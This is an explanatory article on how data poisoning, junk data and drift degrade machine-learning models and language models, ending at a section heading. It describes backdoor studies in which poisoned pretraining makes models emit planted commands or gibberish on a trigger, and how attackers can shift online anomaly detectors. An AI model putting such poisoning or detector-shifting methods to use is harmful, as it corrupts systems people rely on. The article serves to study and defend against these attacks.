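# How Data Poisoning Gradually Degrades AI Models and How Their Errors Harm Users

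## What data poisoning and model degradation mean

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that a machine learning model learns from or consults. Unlike ordinary software, which follows rules that a programmer wrote, a model learns most of its behaviour from examples, so anyone who changes the examples can change the behaviour. Model degradation is a lasting fall in the quality of a model's outputs, either overall or on one subject. Poisoning is one of several causes, since mislabelled records and faulty sensors can do the same damage accidentally. The term "corrupted data" covers all such data, whether planted or accidental.

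The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, misled a system that generated detection signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Their report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2. Its terms are the closest the field has to a standard vocabulary.

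### How a model learns from examples

Take a spam filter. A developer collects old messages, each with a label, "spam" or "legitimate". A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model's predictions match the labels as closely as possible. A formula called the loss measures the mismatch. In symbols, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

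$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a message, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's prediction and $\ell$ the penalty for a mismatch. Truth appears nowhere in this formula. The labels stand in for it.

Now suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples is corrupted. This fraction is the poisoned share, and the loss splits into two parts:

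$$L(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{corrupted}}(\theta)$$

When $\alpha$ is small, the clean part of the data usually dominates, but clean examples can outweigh corrupted ones only where both bear on the same kind of input. Suppose 100 training messages contain the word "invoice", and 20 of them are spam. A very simple filter that looks only at that word, trained with the usual log loss, will estimate a 20% chance of spam. If 60 genuine invoices mislabeled as spam are added, 80 of the 160 messages are now labeled spam, and the estimate rises to 50%. In a training set of a million messages, those 60 are only 0.006% of the total. The effect is the same whether the labels were wrong by sabotage or by mistake.

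Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn in much the same way, except that nobody labels the text. The algorithm hides the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word) and penalises the model for a bad guess. Because the correct answer is whatever word the text contains, a page of fluent falsehoods works like a batch of mislabelled examples.

### Where data enters

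Models take in the most data during their first stage of training, called pre-training. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens. Developers scrape the public web to get that much text, and they rely on automatic filters because no staff could read it all.

The next stage is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a much smaller dataset, such as example answers written by people, to suit it to a particular job. Each example has more influence because there are fewer of them. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, fine-tuned a model whose parameters anyone can download until it reliably wrote code with a serious security hole. The work took about an hour and cost under $100.

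Some AI models undergo continual training, meaning they are updated on newly collected data after their initial training. This gives outsiders an ongoing opportunity to corrupt them. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and users corrupted it so quickly that the company withdrew it within about a day. Vassilev and colleagues list Tay beside attacks on Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and point out that all these attackers relied on the model being updated after its release.

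Data also reaches a model while people are using it. A dosing tool, which suggests how much of a drug to give, needs the patient's weight and kidney results. Many chatbots use retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. A wrong weight or a false document makes the answer wrong without changing the model's parameters, and the error goes away once somebody removes the bad input. False documents can affect answers quickly. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist whose invented web page turned up in chatbots' answers within a day.

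Sources differ on whether this last route counts as poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" only for attacks on training, and call attacks through documents that a model reads in use "indirect prompt injection". Everyday usage is looser. Arab48's *دراسة تحذّر من سهولة التلاعب بمخرجات الذكاء الاصطناعي عبر محتوى المستخدمين* (2026), a news report in Arabic, applies the word to misleading text planted where AI search tools will find it. The narrow sense is useful to security engineers because the two kinds of attack need different fixes, but the looser sense is better for tracing harm to users, who cannot tell which route led to a wrong answer.

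### Indiscriminate poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability attack stops people from getting any useful service from the system. An integrity attack leaves the system running but changes some of its outputs to serve the attacker's purpose. Poisoning can be used for either. Theft of private data and the removal of safety restrictions are separate goals that have little to do with degradation.

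Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes a model worse overall. In a 2008 attack of this kind, Nelson and colleagues taught a spam filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, and it began to flag legitimate mail. The attack aims to make the owner lose so many real messages that they switch the filter off. Vassilev and colleagues note that monitoring the usual performance figures normally reveals this kind of damage.

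Targeted poisoning makes a model wrong on chosen subjects and leaves the rest intact. For example, a poisoned dosing tool might be right for nearly everyone but suggest too much of one blood thinner for patients with failing kidneys. If those patients are one in 200, getting all of them wrong lowers the tool's accuracy over a whole test set by only half a percentage point. Under NIST's strict definition, a targeted attack changes predictions on a small number of chosen cases. A broader version, subpopulation poisoning, affects everyone who shares certain features, as in the kidney example. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite a proof that no general defence against the subpopulation version is possible.

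A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A spam filter with a backdoor might sort mail perfectly for years but let through any message containing an odd phrase the attacker chose. The idea dates from 2017, when Gu and colleagues trained image classifiers to give a wrong answer whenever a small patch appeared in the picture. Backdoors are harder to carry out than other poisoning because the attacker has to influence both the training data and the later input. They are also much harder to find by chance, since an ordinary test set will not contain the trigger.

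Backdoors can survive a lot of later training on clean data. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. They corrupted 0.1% of the text in the first training of language models, then did all later training on clean data, turning the models into agents that issue computer commands. With the trigger present, the largest model produced the planted command in 92.7% of test cases. A case counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt must be lower. The researchers recorded no misfires on ordinary requests.

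### Damage without an attacker

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues explicitly excludes flaws that arise without an adversary, such as simple inaccuracy. That makes sense for a security document, but it leaves out a large part of what can degrade a model.

Accidental data errors are the problem most similar to poisoning. A radiographer might tick the wrong box, or a hospital might export weights in pounds into a column that the developer reads as kilograms. The training algorithm treats these errors exactly as it treats sabotage. Accidental errors tend to be scattered across the data, whereas an attacker can place every corrupted item where it will do the most damage. This tendency is weak, though, and the mix-up over pounds would inflate the weight of every patient from that hospital.

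Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives. For example, spammers may move on to a new fraud, or a clinic may start treating older patients. A model trained on earlier data then loses accuracy, even though every record it learned from was correct. Guidance that the NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, wrote with the FBI and other agencies treats poisoned data, data drift and the data supply chain as separate risks. Model collapse is another problem, in which generative models lose accuracy and variety because developers train them repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

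All of these can look the same to a user, who sees only that a tool that used to be right is now wrong. The cause matters to whoever has to repair the tool, because the usual remedy for drift is to retrain on fresh data, and a patient attacker can poison that data. Vassilev and colleagues describe this problem in industrial plants, where operators retrain attack detectors on recent sensor readings to keep up with gradual changes in the machinery. An intruder who can imitate those readings may teach the detector to ignore a real attack. Even someone who has the training data may be unable to identify the cause. Khaddaj and colleagues, whose work is summarised in the taxonomy, showed that without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data.

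### Who corrupts data, and why

Criminals poison data to get past security systems. Around the time of the Tay episode, attackers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's spam classifier so that it would miss the malicious messages they sent later. In the VirusTotal case, someone submitted altered samples of a ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family.

Businesses competing for customers have a milder motive and perhaps an easier job. Arab48 reports a Cornell University study in which one promotional comment on Reddit was enough for AI search answers to recommend a restaurant, and it describes a growing market for this kind of promotion. A firm could use the same method to disparage a rival, but the evidence covers only firms promoting themselves.

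Propagandists want their version of events in AI models' answers. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group that tracks disinformation, counted about 40,000 English-language items from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian sites, in Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers draw training text. A year earlier, the archive held 37. DFRLab expects this to skew language models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The items are a very small share of the billions of pages in the archive, but they are concentrated on a few subjects, where a small share can still affect a model.

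Careless suppliers introduce errors without intending to. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in generative AI, separate organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the product. An error made at one firm passes to the next without warning, and often nobody checks for it even though nobody has hidden it.

Some people poison data in protest. The Stuff essay *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience?* (2026) places this in the tradition of labour sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls. The tactic is rarer than its publicity suggests. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 3,312 posts in 25 Reddit communities that discussed or reported some action against AI. Only 4.6% involved data poisoning, although that count leaves out most posts about Nightshade, a tool artists use to alter their pictures to mislead image generators.

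The best-known protest of this kind is Poison Fountain, which came to public notice in January 2026. It supplies website owners with an endless stream of faulty text and code to serve to the crawlers that gather training data. According to Futurism, the organisers cited on their website the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and said they wanted to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One insider, who said the members work for major US AI companies, called the project a weapon and argued that regulation could not work now that the technology had spread worldwide.

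Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026 and checked 322 documents by hand. Of those checked, 68% had at least one real defect, such as broken logic or an invented fact. One fluent sports report covered a game by the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. Public filtering pipelines let the service's code through about as often as genuine code, while results for its prose varied widely between pipelines. Common Crawl captured the service's output 14 times between January and June 2026.

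Zhang and colleagues trained no models on this material, and nobody appears to have published evidence that Poison Fountain has affected a deployed model. There is some reason to doubt that it would. The service generates new text with new mistakes at every request, so the errors share no trigger or subject and give a model little consistent to learn, though this reasoning would need to be tested by experiment. Still, the organisers aim to cause indiscriminate damage, which ordinary performance figures tend to reveal, so their success should be hard to miss.

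### From bad data to harm

Corrupted data harms users when it affects a model's output and someone acts on that output. Suppose some of the weights used to train a dosing tool are in pounds instead of kilograms. The tool learns a distorted relation between weight and dose. Months later it suggests a wrong dose for a child, a nurse accepts it, and the child falls ill. Each step depends on the one before, and any of them may fail to happen. A filter may catch the bad records, clean records may outweigh them, or a pharmacist may notice that the dose looks odd. If the nurse follows the tool when her own judgement or a quick check would have done better, this is called overreliance, and the resulting injury is called downstream harm.

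People who call this process gradual may mean one of three things. Damage can rise with the amount of bad data, as the invoice filter's estimate did. It can build up over time, as a model under continual training takes in a little more corrupted data at each update. Or harm to users can add up unnoticed, even after the model has stopped changing. For example, a single bad training run can leave a dosing tool with a fixed error that affects one patient a week. After a year, 52 people have received the wrong dose, though the tool is no less accurate than when it was first used.

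## How much damage a given amount of bad data does

Poisoning 5% of a model's training data can do almost no damage, or it can make the model wrong about an entire group of people, depending mostly on which examples contain the errors. Computer scientists worked out why for simple yes-or-no classifiers in the 1980s and early 1990s, and their results still help explain experiments on language models.

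### Errors scattered at random

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, describe a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. During training she searches every traveller, records whether each one is a smuggler, and then chooses a rule based on what she could see before the search, such as nervousness. Some of her records are wrong because she missed a stash or somebody hid contraband in an innocent person's bag. Angluin and Laird assume that each record has the same probability $h$ of being wrong, independently of the others, and that $h$ is below one half.

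The official has a list of possible rules, one of which is correct. If all her notes were right, she could cross out any rule that disagreed with even one of them. With some notes wrong, even the correct rule will disagree with a few, so she picks the rule that disagrees least often. Let $d$ be a rule's true error, the share of travellers it gets wrong. The rule disagrees with a note when the rule is wrong and the note is right, or when the rule is right and the note is wrong:

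$$\text{disagreement} = d(1-h) + (1-d)h = h + d(1-2h)$$

Because $1-2h$ is positive, a rule with a larger true error always has a larger expected disagreement. The correct rule, with $d = 0$, therefore still has the lowest expected disagreement, but its lead shrinks as more of the notes are wrong. With perfect notes, the correct rule disagrees with 0% of them, and a rule that gets 10% of travellers wrong disagrees with 10%. If 20% of the notes are wrong, the figures are 20% and 26%, and if 40% are wrong, they are 40% and 42%.

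More examples make up for the smaller lead. Chance variation in a measured percentage falls with the square root of the number of examples, so it takes 25 times as many examples to detect a lead that is five times smaller. In general, random errors multiply the data needed by about

$$\frac{1}{(1-2h)^2}$$

which is 2.8 at an error rate of 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. At 50% the labels are coin tosses, and no amount of data helps. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a full version of the guarantee. To choose among $N$ rules and end up, with probability at least $1-\delta$, with one whose true error is below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to have

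$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2h)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples. For 1,000 rules, a 10% error and 95% confidence, this comes to about 5,900 examples when 20% of the labels are wrong and 53,000 when 40% are. Later bounds ask for fewer examples but keep the same multiplier. Paying several people to label each item and taking a majority vote does not avoid the cost. According to *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019), the total number of labels comes out about the same, or slightly higher.

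If the errors are scattered, the official can also estimate how common they are without rechecking any notes, as long as the correct rule is on her list. The correct rule disagrees with a fraction $h$ of the notes and no rule is expected to disagree with fewer, so the lowest disagreement on the list estimates the error rate.

All of this assumes that the errors are spread evenly. Suppose that one traveller in ten arrives by ferry, that 60% of the notes on ferry passengers are wrong, and that every other note is right. Only 6% of all the notes are wrong, but the correct rule disagrees with all of those, while a rule that gets every ferry passenger wrong disagrees with only 4%. The official therefore picks the bad rule, and more data makes her more confident in it. Angluin and Laird give a similar example. The error rate can differ between kinds of cases without causing this problem, as long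 as it stays below one half for each kind. An accidental error confined to one source, such as a hospital that records weights in pounds, can easily push the rate to one half or more for the patients it affects.

Real training algorithms also fall short of the ideal learner in this argument. Angluin and Laird proved that even for very simple kinds of rule, finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples can take an impractical amount of computing. Working systems use approximations instead, which may handle wrong labels less well.

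### Errors placed on purpose

In 1993 Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, analysed the worst case. With probability $b$, each training example falls into the hands of an adversary, who can replace both the input and its label with anything at all. The adversary knows the correct rule and can watch the learning algorithm at work. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ unless $b$ is smaller than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Turned around, this puts a floor under the error that an algorithm can promise:

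$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \frac{b}{1-b}$$

The error floor is 1% when 1% of the examples are malicious, 5.3% when 5% are, and 25% when 20% are. More data and faster computers do not lower it.

The proof needs only two kinds of case, and Diochnos presents a simplified version that fits the dosing tool from the previous section. Suppose an attacker controls 50 of 1,000 training records. Of the 950 honest records, 900 concern ordinary patients and 50 concern patients with failing kidneys, for whom the right answer is "reduce the dose". The attacker makes all 50 planted records about kidney patients and labels them "full dose", so the algorithm has 50 records for each answer. It would have the same data if "full dose" were correct and the attacker had planted "reduce the dose", so it can't tell from the records which answer is right. An algorithm that is right in one of these situations is wrong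 in the other. Kidney patients are 50 of the 950 real patients, so no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 5.3%. With a million records in the same proportions, the tie would remain, at 50,000 against 50,000.

If 5% of the labels had been flipped at random instead, two or three of the 50 kidney records would have been wrong, and the 47 or so correct ones would have outweighed them.

An attacker can do more harm than random error by choosing which cases to corrupt and concentrating the false records on a few of them. The 60 mislabelled invoices skewed the spam filter this way, whereas flipping 60 labels at random among a million messages would probably leave every message about invoices correctly labelled. Diochnos also considers a weaker adversary, who receives randomly chosen examples and can change only their labels. This adversary is no harder to deal with than random flipping at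 the same rate, because the correct labels still outnumber the wrong ones for every kind of patient.

By the same arithmetic, an attacker needs little data to mislead a model about a small group. If a group makes up a share $g$ of real cases, an attacker can match the number of its honest records by controlling a share $g/(1+g)$ of the data. For a group that makes up one in 200 patients, that is about 0.5%. This assumes that the model learns about the group mainly from the group's own records. A model that also learns from similar patients might be harder to mislead, or the error might spread to those patients too.

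The error also has an upper limit. Kearns and Li showed that, with a large enough sample, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples gives an error of at most about four times $b$. At a 5% malicious rate, the lowest error that can be guaranteed is therefore between 5.3% and 20%. In this idealised setting, a small malicious share cannot ruin the whole model, though it can ruin it for a small group.

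Some attackers can see an entire dataset and choose which honest records to overwrite, as a dishonest employee could. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that this freedom hardly helps attackers against learning methods that have to work on any distribution of data. If an efficient method of this kind can tolerate malicious examples placed at random, another efficient method can tolerate the same rate of examples placed by choice, with almost the same accuracy. For methods designed around one known distribution, the gap between the two kinds of attack can be arbitrarily large, assuming that certain standard cryptographic tools are possible. A method that withstands bad records arriving at random may therefore fail against someone who can edit the database.

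### Experiments on classifiers

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random label flipping with backdoors. They used two standard collections of small greyscale pictures, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), each with ten classes. They trained three common classifiers on 8,000 pictures from each collection and tested them on 2,000 clean ones. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both classify pictures by adding up weighted pixel values. The random forest combines the decisions of 100 sets of simple branching rules. For the label-flipping test, they gave randomly chosen pictures random wrong labels. The table shows accuracy on the clean test pictures, in per cent.

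| Pictures | Classifier | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.1 | 87.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| Digits | Linear SVM | 84.0 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 79.1 |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 83.0 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 78.0 |
| Clothing | Linear SVM | 76.7 | 71.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Clothing | Random forest | 84.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.4 |

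Logistic regression got steadily worse, and flipping the first 5% of labels did more damage than flipping the same amount later. The random forest hardly changed. Its largest drop was 0.75 points, or 15 of the 2,000 pictures, which could easily be chance. In theory, classifiers should withstand random flips here, since even at 20% the correct label is far more common than any particular wrong one. The linear models probably suffered because they had few examples for the number of pixels, and because a picture with a badly wrong label can shift their boundaries a long way. Khan and Abusaqer used only one random seed, so small differences between cells mean little. Still, the table shows that the damage from a given share of poisoned data depends on the classifier. At 20% flipped labels, the loss on digits ranges from less than one point to seven.

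For the backdoor test, they added a small white square to some training pictures and labelled them all as one chosen class. The three classifiers then assigned between 96.7% and 100% of the test pictures with the square to that class. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points on the digits and 3.3 points on the clothing pictures, where the linear SVM had the largest loss at a 20% share. The attack almost always succeeded even at 5%, the lowest share they tried, so the experiment cannot show how small a share would be enough. The random forest, the classifier least affected by wrong labels, had no resistance to the backdoor.

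Neural networks can fail much more severely under some conditions. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) attacked a small image network learning to sort colour photographs into ten classes. When they poisoned 1% of the training points, training broke down in three runs out of four. They describe the result as random-level performance, which is about 10% accuracy for ten classes. They report that earlier poisoning attacks on neural networks had only slightly reduced accuracy.

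This error exceeds the ceiling of four times the malicious share, about 4% here, because that ceiling applies to an algorithm that can compare every possible rule with all of the data. A neural network learns in small steps, each based on a small batch of examples, and an attacker who can watch the steps can push it further off course each time.

Bouaziz and colleagues gave their attacker this power. The attacker always knew the network's parameters and training method, had a separate set of similar photographs, and could insert new poisoned pictures at every step. People who plant pages on the web have nothing like this access, although a participant in a shared training project might have some of it. The attack also depended on the training method. The network did not collapse when it learned with Adam, a very common method that rescales each step. Even with 20% of the points poisoned,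 its best accuracy fell only from 67% to between 61% and 63%, though it took several times as long to reach that accuracy. A vision transformer, a more modern type of image network, was also vulnerable, but the attack was far less successful and needed more poisoned points. The 1% result shows what is possible, but it is a poor guide to the damage to expect from 1% of bad data in an ordinary training set.

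### Junk posts and language models

Much of the bad text on the web is low-quality material that nobody planted to harm a model. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether such text makes language models worse. They continued training four models whose parameters are public, Meta's Llama 3 8B and three Alibaba Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on posts from Twitter/X.

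They defined junk in two ways. Engagement junk meant posts under 30 tokens that had attracted more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The matching control posts were over 100 tokens long and had drawn no reactions. Quality junk meant superficial or sensational posts, such as conspiracy theories and clickbait. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sorted these from the better posts, and its choices agreed with those of three graduate students 76% of the time. Neither definition requires a post to be false, so the study tested poor data rather than strictly corrupted data.

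The controls are important because any extra training can change a model. Xing and colleagues gave the junk and control groups the same amount of text, about 1.2 million tokens for the engagement comparison, and trained them the same way. They then trained every model on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers. For the detailed comparison, they also trained a copy of Llama 3 8B on these examples that had not been trained on any posts, called the untouched model below.

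Across the four models, training on junk posts lowered scores for reasoning, understanding long texts and refusing harmful requests, compared with training on control posts. Four models are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The most informative results come from Llama 3 8B, which Xing and colleagues trained on different mixtures of junk and control posts. The model answered ARC-Challenge's school science questions after being told to reason step by step. RULER measures how well a model finds and combines information in long texts. AdvBench tests responses to harmful requests, and a higher score is worse.

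| Test | Type of junk | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% | Untouched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Engagement | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 | 77.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Quality | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 | 77.2 |
| RULER | Engagement | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 93.9 |
| RULER | Quality | 93.8 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| AdvBench risk | Engagement | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 61.4 |
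| AdvBench risk | Quality | 83.8 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 84.4 | 61.4 |

On ARC-Challenge, 20% engagement junk lowered the score by less than a point, which may well be chance. The losses then grew faster as the share of junk rose, and nearly half of the total fall came between 80% and 100% junk.

The control model's ARC-Challenge score also fell, from 77.2 to 72.1, after training on 1.2 million tokens of long, ignored posts and no junk. The model trained only on engagement junk scored 20 points below the untouched model, but about five of those points were due to the extra training on posts of any sort. Without a control group, all 20 points would have seemed to come from the junk.

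Junk selected for poor quality did much less harm. The model's ARC-Challenge score stayed level with its control's as long as at least a fifth of the text was decent, and fell by about nine points only when no better posts remained. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each additional piece of sensational writing degrades a model slightly.

The safety scores have no clear relationship to the amount of junk data. The control model in the quality comparison had already risen from 61.4 to 83.8 on AdvBench, so most of the loss of safety came from the additional training. Xing and colleagues also reported more "psychopathy" on a personality test in models trained on engagement junk. The score was 2.2 for the untouched model, 39.7 for the control, 29.4 at 50% junk and 75.7 at 100%. In the quality comparison, it was lower at 80% junk than at zero. These scores are too erratic to support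 a claim that more junk steadily worsens a model's personality.

Engagement junk combines two properties, shortness and popularity, so Xing and colleagues tested each by itself. Posts chosen only for their popularity lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 16.6 points relative to their control, and posts chosen only for being short lowered it by 10. For long texts, shortness did more damage than popularity. The effect of popularity is stranger, because popularity is not a property of the words. Popular posts presumably share some style or subject that hurts reasoning, but the experiment does not identify it.

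GPT-4o-mini sorted the ARC-Challenge failures by type. In 84% of the failures after training on engagement junk, the model had answered without any reasoning. The same was true of over 70% of failures in the other groups, so junk made an existing weakness worse. One explanation is that a model trained on short, punchy posts learns to write short, punchy answers. If so, the model might still be able to reason but do it less often.

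Xing and colleagues tested this by trying to repair the model trained only on engagement junk. When they asked it to criticise its own reasoning and try again, its error rate rose further. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked better, and after six rounds the model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the untouched model. However, a stronger model's criticism also supplies facts and logic, so this does not prove that the original ability was intact.

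They then tried to repair the models with more training. They increased the instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000 (4.8 times as many tokens as the junk) and separately added up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The instruction examples helped more than the web text, but neither fully undid the damage. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points behind the baseline on ARC-Challenge, 9 points behind on RULER and 17.4 points worse on AdvBench. If the baseline is the untouched model in the table, repair recovered only about three of the 20 points lost on ARC-Challenge, but more than half of the loss on RULER.

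These amounts of repair text are tiny by developers' standards, so the results do not show that the damage is permanent. The 1.2 million tokens of junk were also a tiny amount, less than a millionth of the trillions of tokens that language models learn from. The junk was close to 0% of all the text Llama 3 8B had ever trained on but 100% of its most recent training text, and the model's behaviour reflected the recent text. A developer calculating the share of bad data therefore has to decide which training text to count, especially when falsehoods recur over successive updates.

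### When the number of documents matters more than the share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Davies and Gal (2025) reported an experiment in which the share of poisoned training data hardly mattered. Their Oxford group ran it with the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. During pre-training, the team planted a backdoor in language models that made them produce gibberish after reading a particular trigger phrase.

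According to Anthropic, earlier research had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the training data. If so, larger models should be harder to poison, because they train on more text. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text suited to its size, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

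One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in any model, but 250 or more did so at every size. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but needed no more poisoned documents. For the largest, 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training text. With 250 documents, however, the smallest model's output became garbled later in training and less severely than the others', while with 500 the results for all four sizes overlapped. In the two sizes that were each trained on different amounts of text, the backdoor also appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

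The explanation is probably the same as for the spam filter and the kidney patients. If a trigger phrase appears only in poisoned documents, the poisoned share of the documents containing it is 100%, however large the training set is. The model only needs enough of these documents to learn what follows the phrase, and in this experiment that took between 100 and 250.

Without the trigger phrase, the poisoned models wrote normally, so this was not a general decline. A user would notice nothing until a text contained the phrase, and would then see obvious nonsense rather than a plausible mistake. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety rules, and that nobody yet knows whether the constant number of poisoned documents holds for these behaviours or for models above 13 billion parameters. An attacker would also have to get the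 documents past a developer's filters, and the backdoor would have to survive the training that follows pre-training. Anthropic considers getting chosen pages into the data a bigger obstacle for attackers than writing enough of them.

False claims about real subjects, such as medical misinformation in training text, fall between a unique trigger phrase and ordinary junk, because they compete with accurate text on the same subject. So 250 false pages should have little effect on what a model learns about a well-known drug with many thousands of accurate pages, and much more effect for a rare drug with a few dozen. The 250-document experiment did not test this, since its trigger had no accurate text to compete with.

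## How damage builds up when a model is updated repeatedly

A model trained once is exposed to a single collection of bad data, but repeated updates can each add a few corrupted records that push the model in the same direction for years. Whether the errors accumulate or level off depends mostly on how much clean data arrives with the corrupted records.

### The update step

Training algorithms improve a model in many small steps, each based on one batch of examples. If $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ steps and $L_t$ for the loss on the newest batch, the next parameters are

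$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L_t(\theta_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla L_t$ points in the direction that raises the loss on that batch fastest, so a step in the opposite direction lowers it. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

In the formula, earlier batches influence the next model only through $\theta_t$, and each new step can overwrite part of what they contributed. Some developers therefore keep old examples and train on them again, which is known as replay.

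The rule also gives a falsehood more force than a repeated truth. With the log loss that language models use, an example raises the score of the answer it contains in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave that answer. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a 95% chance of being the capital of France and "Marseille" 2%. Another sentence naming Paris raises its score with a strength of 0.05, while a sentence naming Marseille does so with a strength of 0.98, nearly 20 times as much. This lets a model learn news quickly, but the formula treats true and false examples the same way.

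A system that learns from its users or from new web text can be fed poisoned data for as long as it runs, and an attacker can watch the results and try again. But many deployed language models keep their parameters fixed, as Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) point out in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, so a lie typed into a chat usually doesn't change the model. The lie could still reach a later version if the developer trains on conversations or user ratings.

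### A constant minority of bad data

Consider a detector that looks for unusual records, such as strange network traffic. It keeps a running centre $c$ of "normal" data and flags anything more than 3 units away. At each update it moves the centre a tenth of the way to the mean $m$ of the newest batch:

$$c_{\text{new}} = c + 0.1\,(m - c)$$

This is the update step above with a learning rate of 0.1, if the loss is half the average squared distance between the centre and the records.

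The honest records average 0, and the detector's centre, $c$, also starts at 0. An attacker then plants 5% of every batch 3 units above the current centre, at the edge of what the detector accepts. The batch mean becomes $0.95 \times 0 + 0.05\,(c+3)$, and moving the centre 10% of the way to that mean gives $c_{\text{new}} = 0.905\,c + 0.015$.

| Updates | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
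| Centre | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.062 | 0.100 | 0.136 | 0.157 |

The centre creeps upwards and then almost stops. The planted records always push with the same strength, $0.05 \times 3 = 0.15$. The honest records pull back with a strength of $0.95\,c$, which grows as the centre moves away from them. The two are equal when

$$c = \frac{0.05 \times 3}{0.95} = 0.158$$

The detector at first flags a malicious record at 3.1 but lets it through from the 11th update on. It never lets through one at 3.2. A more cautious detector that moved a hundredth of the way each time would end up at the same 0.158, but after about ten times as many updates. If the planted records stop, the centre loses a tenth of its remaining error at every update, so more than half the error is gone after seven.

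Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved a general version of this result. If a share $\nu$ of the records is malicious and every honest record counts, the expected shift never exceeds

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

times the detector's radius, the distance at which it starts to flag records. For 5% and a radius of 3, that is the 0.158 in the example. The expression is the same as Kearns and Li's floor on the error of a classifier, because both compare the number of bad records with the number of honest ones.

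If all the new data is planted, an attacker can move the detector without limit. Kloft and Laskov showed that a detector with a memory of $n$ records then moves by up to one radius for every $n$ planted records, in a straight line for as long as the attack lasts. A detector that averages everything it has ever seen is much harder to move, because each new record counts for less than the one before. Moving it five radii takes about 147 times as many planted records as it started with, compared with five times for the detector with a fixed memory. However, it also adapts very slowly to genuine drift.

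### When the model starts rejecting honest records

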